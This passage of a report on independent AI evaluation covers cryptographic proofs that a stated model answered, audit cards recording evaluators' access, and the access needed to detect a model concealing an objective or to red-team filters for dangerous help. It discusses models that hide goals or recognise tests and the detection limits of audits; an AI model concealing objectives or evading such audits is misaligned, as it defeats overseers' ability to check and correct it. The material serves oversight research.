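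Protecting the test slows the computer by less than 5%. Legal work and code review take far more time, according to Trask and colleagues. The small model in this test fitted on a single chip, but the largest models would need many linked chips.

### Proof that a stated model answered

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chipmaker. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that a provider publish a "model_id", a short code that commits the provider to particular weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing words without revealing any of them. For each answer, the provider would prove that it holds a record of a matching calculation. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

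Proving every step would take too long, so the method checks random samples:

chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Here σ is the share of the calculation that is wrong and k is the number of samples. With 20 samples, the check will miss the problem about once in a million times if half the calculation is wrong, but 82% of the time if 1% is wrong. Song uses hundreds of samples because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until the samples missed the errors. Even so, at his default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would mean each proof needs about 6.6 times as many samples.

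Evaluators could print a model_id in their reports, and customers could then check that their answers came from the version evaluated. If the hospital engineer's provider claimed that Fable had answered when Opus 4.8 had, the provider couldn't produce a valid proof. But a valid proof wouldn't reveal the hidden prompts or show whether the answer was right. It also wouldn't cover a separate filter's decision or text written by another model, such as a reasoning summary, unless the provider committed to those models too.

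Speed has been the main obstacle. *DiFR* (2025) estimated that an older method, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate seems too high, because it assumes a separate proof of about 800 seconds for every token, while figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that one such proof covered roughly 2,000 tokens. Sable's own method is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, which works out to under a minute for 2,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. Part of that gain comes from faster hardware. Sable's method also doesn't yet keep the weights secret.

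*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights. Song's method is meant to hide the weights, but it took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion of them. He works alone, took the measurements himself, and hasn't finished the argument that this version leaks nothing. All these tests used open-weight models, so no one has shown that the methods would work for a product like Claude.

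### Reporting the access itself

The easiest compromise is to publish an audit card with each evaluation, without giving evaluators any more access. The card is a standard form that records who did the evaluation, which version they tested, what access they had and what the developer could change. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. Brundage and colleagues want every report to follow a standard structure and state its level of assurance.

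A single label such as "AL2" wouldn't be enough, because a company may give broad access to the model but few documents or little time. The card should also list the requests the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish what OpenAI refuses it. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors count it against a company when it withholds something without a good reason, as auditors do in other industries.

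Some useful lines on a card reveal no secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR once obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Readers still had only OpenAI's word for it, but the statement was more informative than an ambiguous silence because OpenAI would clearly have been lying if it were false.

Redaction statements, such as the one that opens METR's report on four companies, depend on the evaluator's judgement of which redactions mattered. A third party could check that judgement with the full text. Under AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit.

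### Does this model conceal an objective?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. To investigate whether a model conceals an objective, auditors would need at least:

- the exact version in use, set up so that they can read its activations and retrain copies of it
- control over all the text it receives, including the opening words of its reply
- training data that they can search
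- raw chains of thought and records of real use

Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent got its best results when it had control over the text. The teams that won the 2025 hidden-objective game relied heavily on training data. Records of real use guard against a model that recognises when it is being tested.

Auditors might establish a "yes" with only part of this package, for example a set of training documents that taught the objective and behaviour that matches them. A "no" is much harder, since they have to work out what it means to have found nothing:

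remaining chance = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

p is the chance of a hidden objective before the search, and d is the share of such objectives that the search would find. The formula assumes no false alarms. If p is 10%, an invented figure, and d is 58%, the success rate of the agent's best tool, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

Retraining is on the list partly because it lets auditors estimate d for a particular model. They can plant known objectives in copies of the model and count how many their methods find. An objective that arose by accident may be harder to find than a planted one, so the true remaining chance could be higher than the estimate implies.

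On-site work suits this audit best because the auditors choose each test based on what they have just found. If they had a fixed list of questions, an enclave in which both sides must approve every program would be better.

### Can vetted users obtain dangerous help?

For this question, evaluators need a different package:

- an account like a vetted customer's, with the filters, routing and hidden instructions that customers get
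- the same model without filters or refusals
- the vetting programme's rules and records
- written permission to attack the product, with generous limits on requests

If evaluators get one seriously dangerous answer through a customer's account, and specialists confirm it would work, that shows customers can get such answers. Failed attempts are weaker evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But real attackers don't choose attempts at random, and they share the ones that work.

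The unfiltered version shows whether a "no" depends on the filter, and so might last only until someone finds a way past it.

Evaluators cannot find out by testing the model whether an impostor could pass the vetting by inventing a security company. They need the programme's records, and perhaps permission to submit a false application.

Companies have already provided some of this access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, details of their safeguards, including filter scores and known weaknesses. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary work with both companies.

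This list omits activations and training data because the question is what people can get from a product. A model with a hidden objective could pass the test with a good filter and careful vetting, while a model that conceals nothing could fail by helping whoever asks. Filter settings are likewise irrelevant to the hidden-objective audit, because filters don't change the model's weights.

The precautions also differ. In the hidden-objective audit, the developer mainly has to protect its weights and training methods, which it can do by having evaluators work on-site. The test of vetted users requires little more than AL1 access and the vetting records, but it may leave evaluators with working instructions for an attack. They would have to secure their own computers and wait to publish any method of bypassing the filter until the developer had fixed the flaw.
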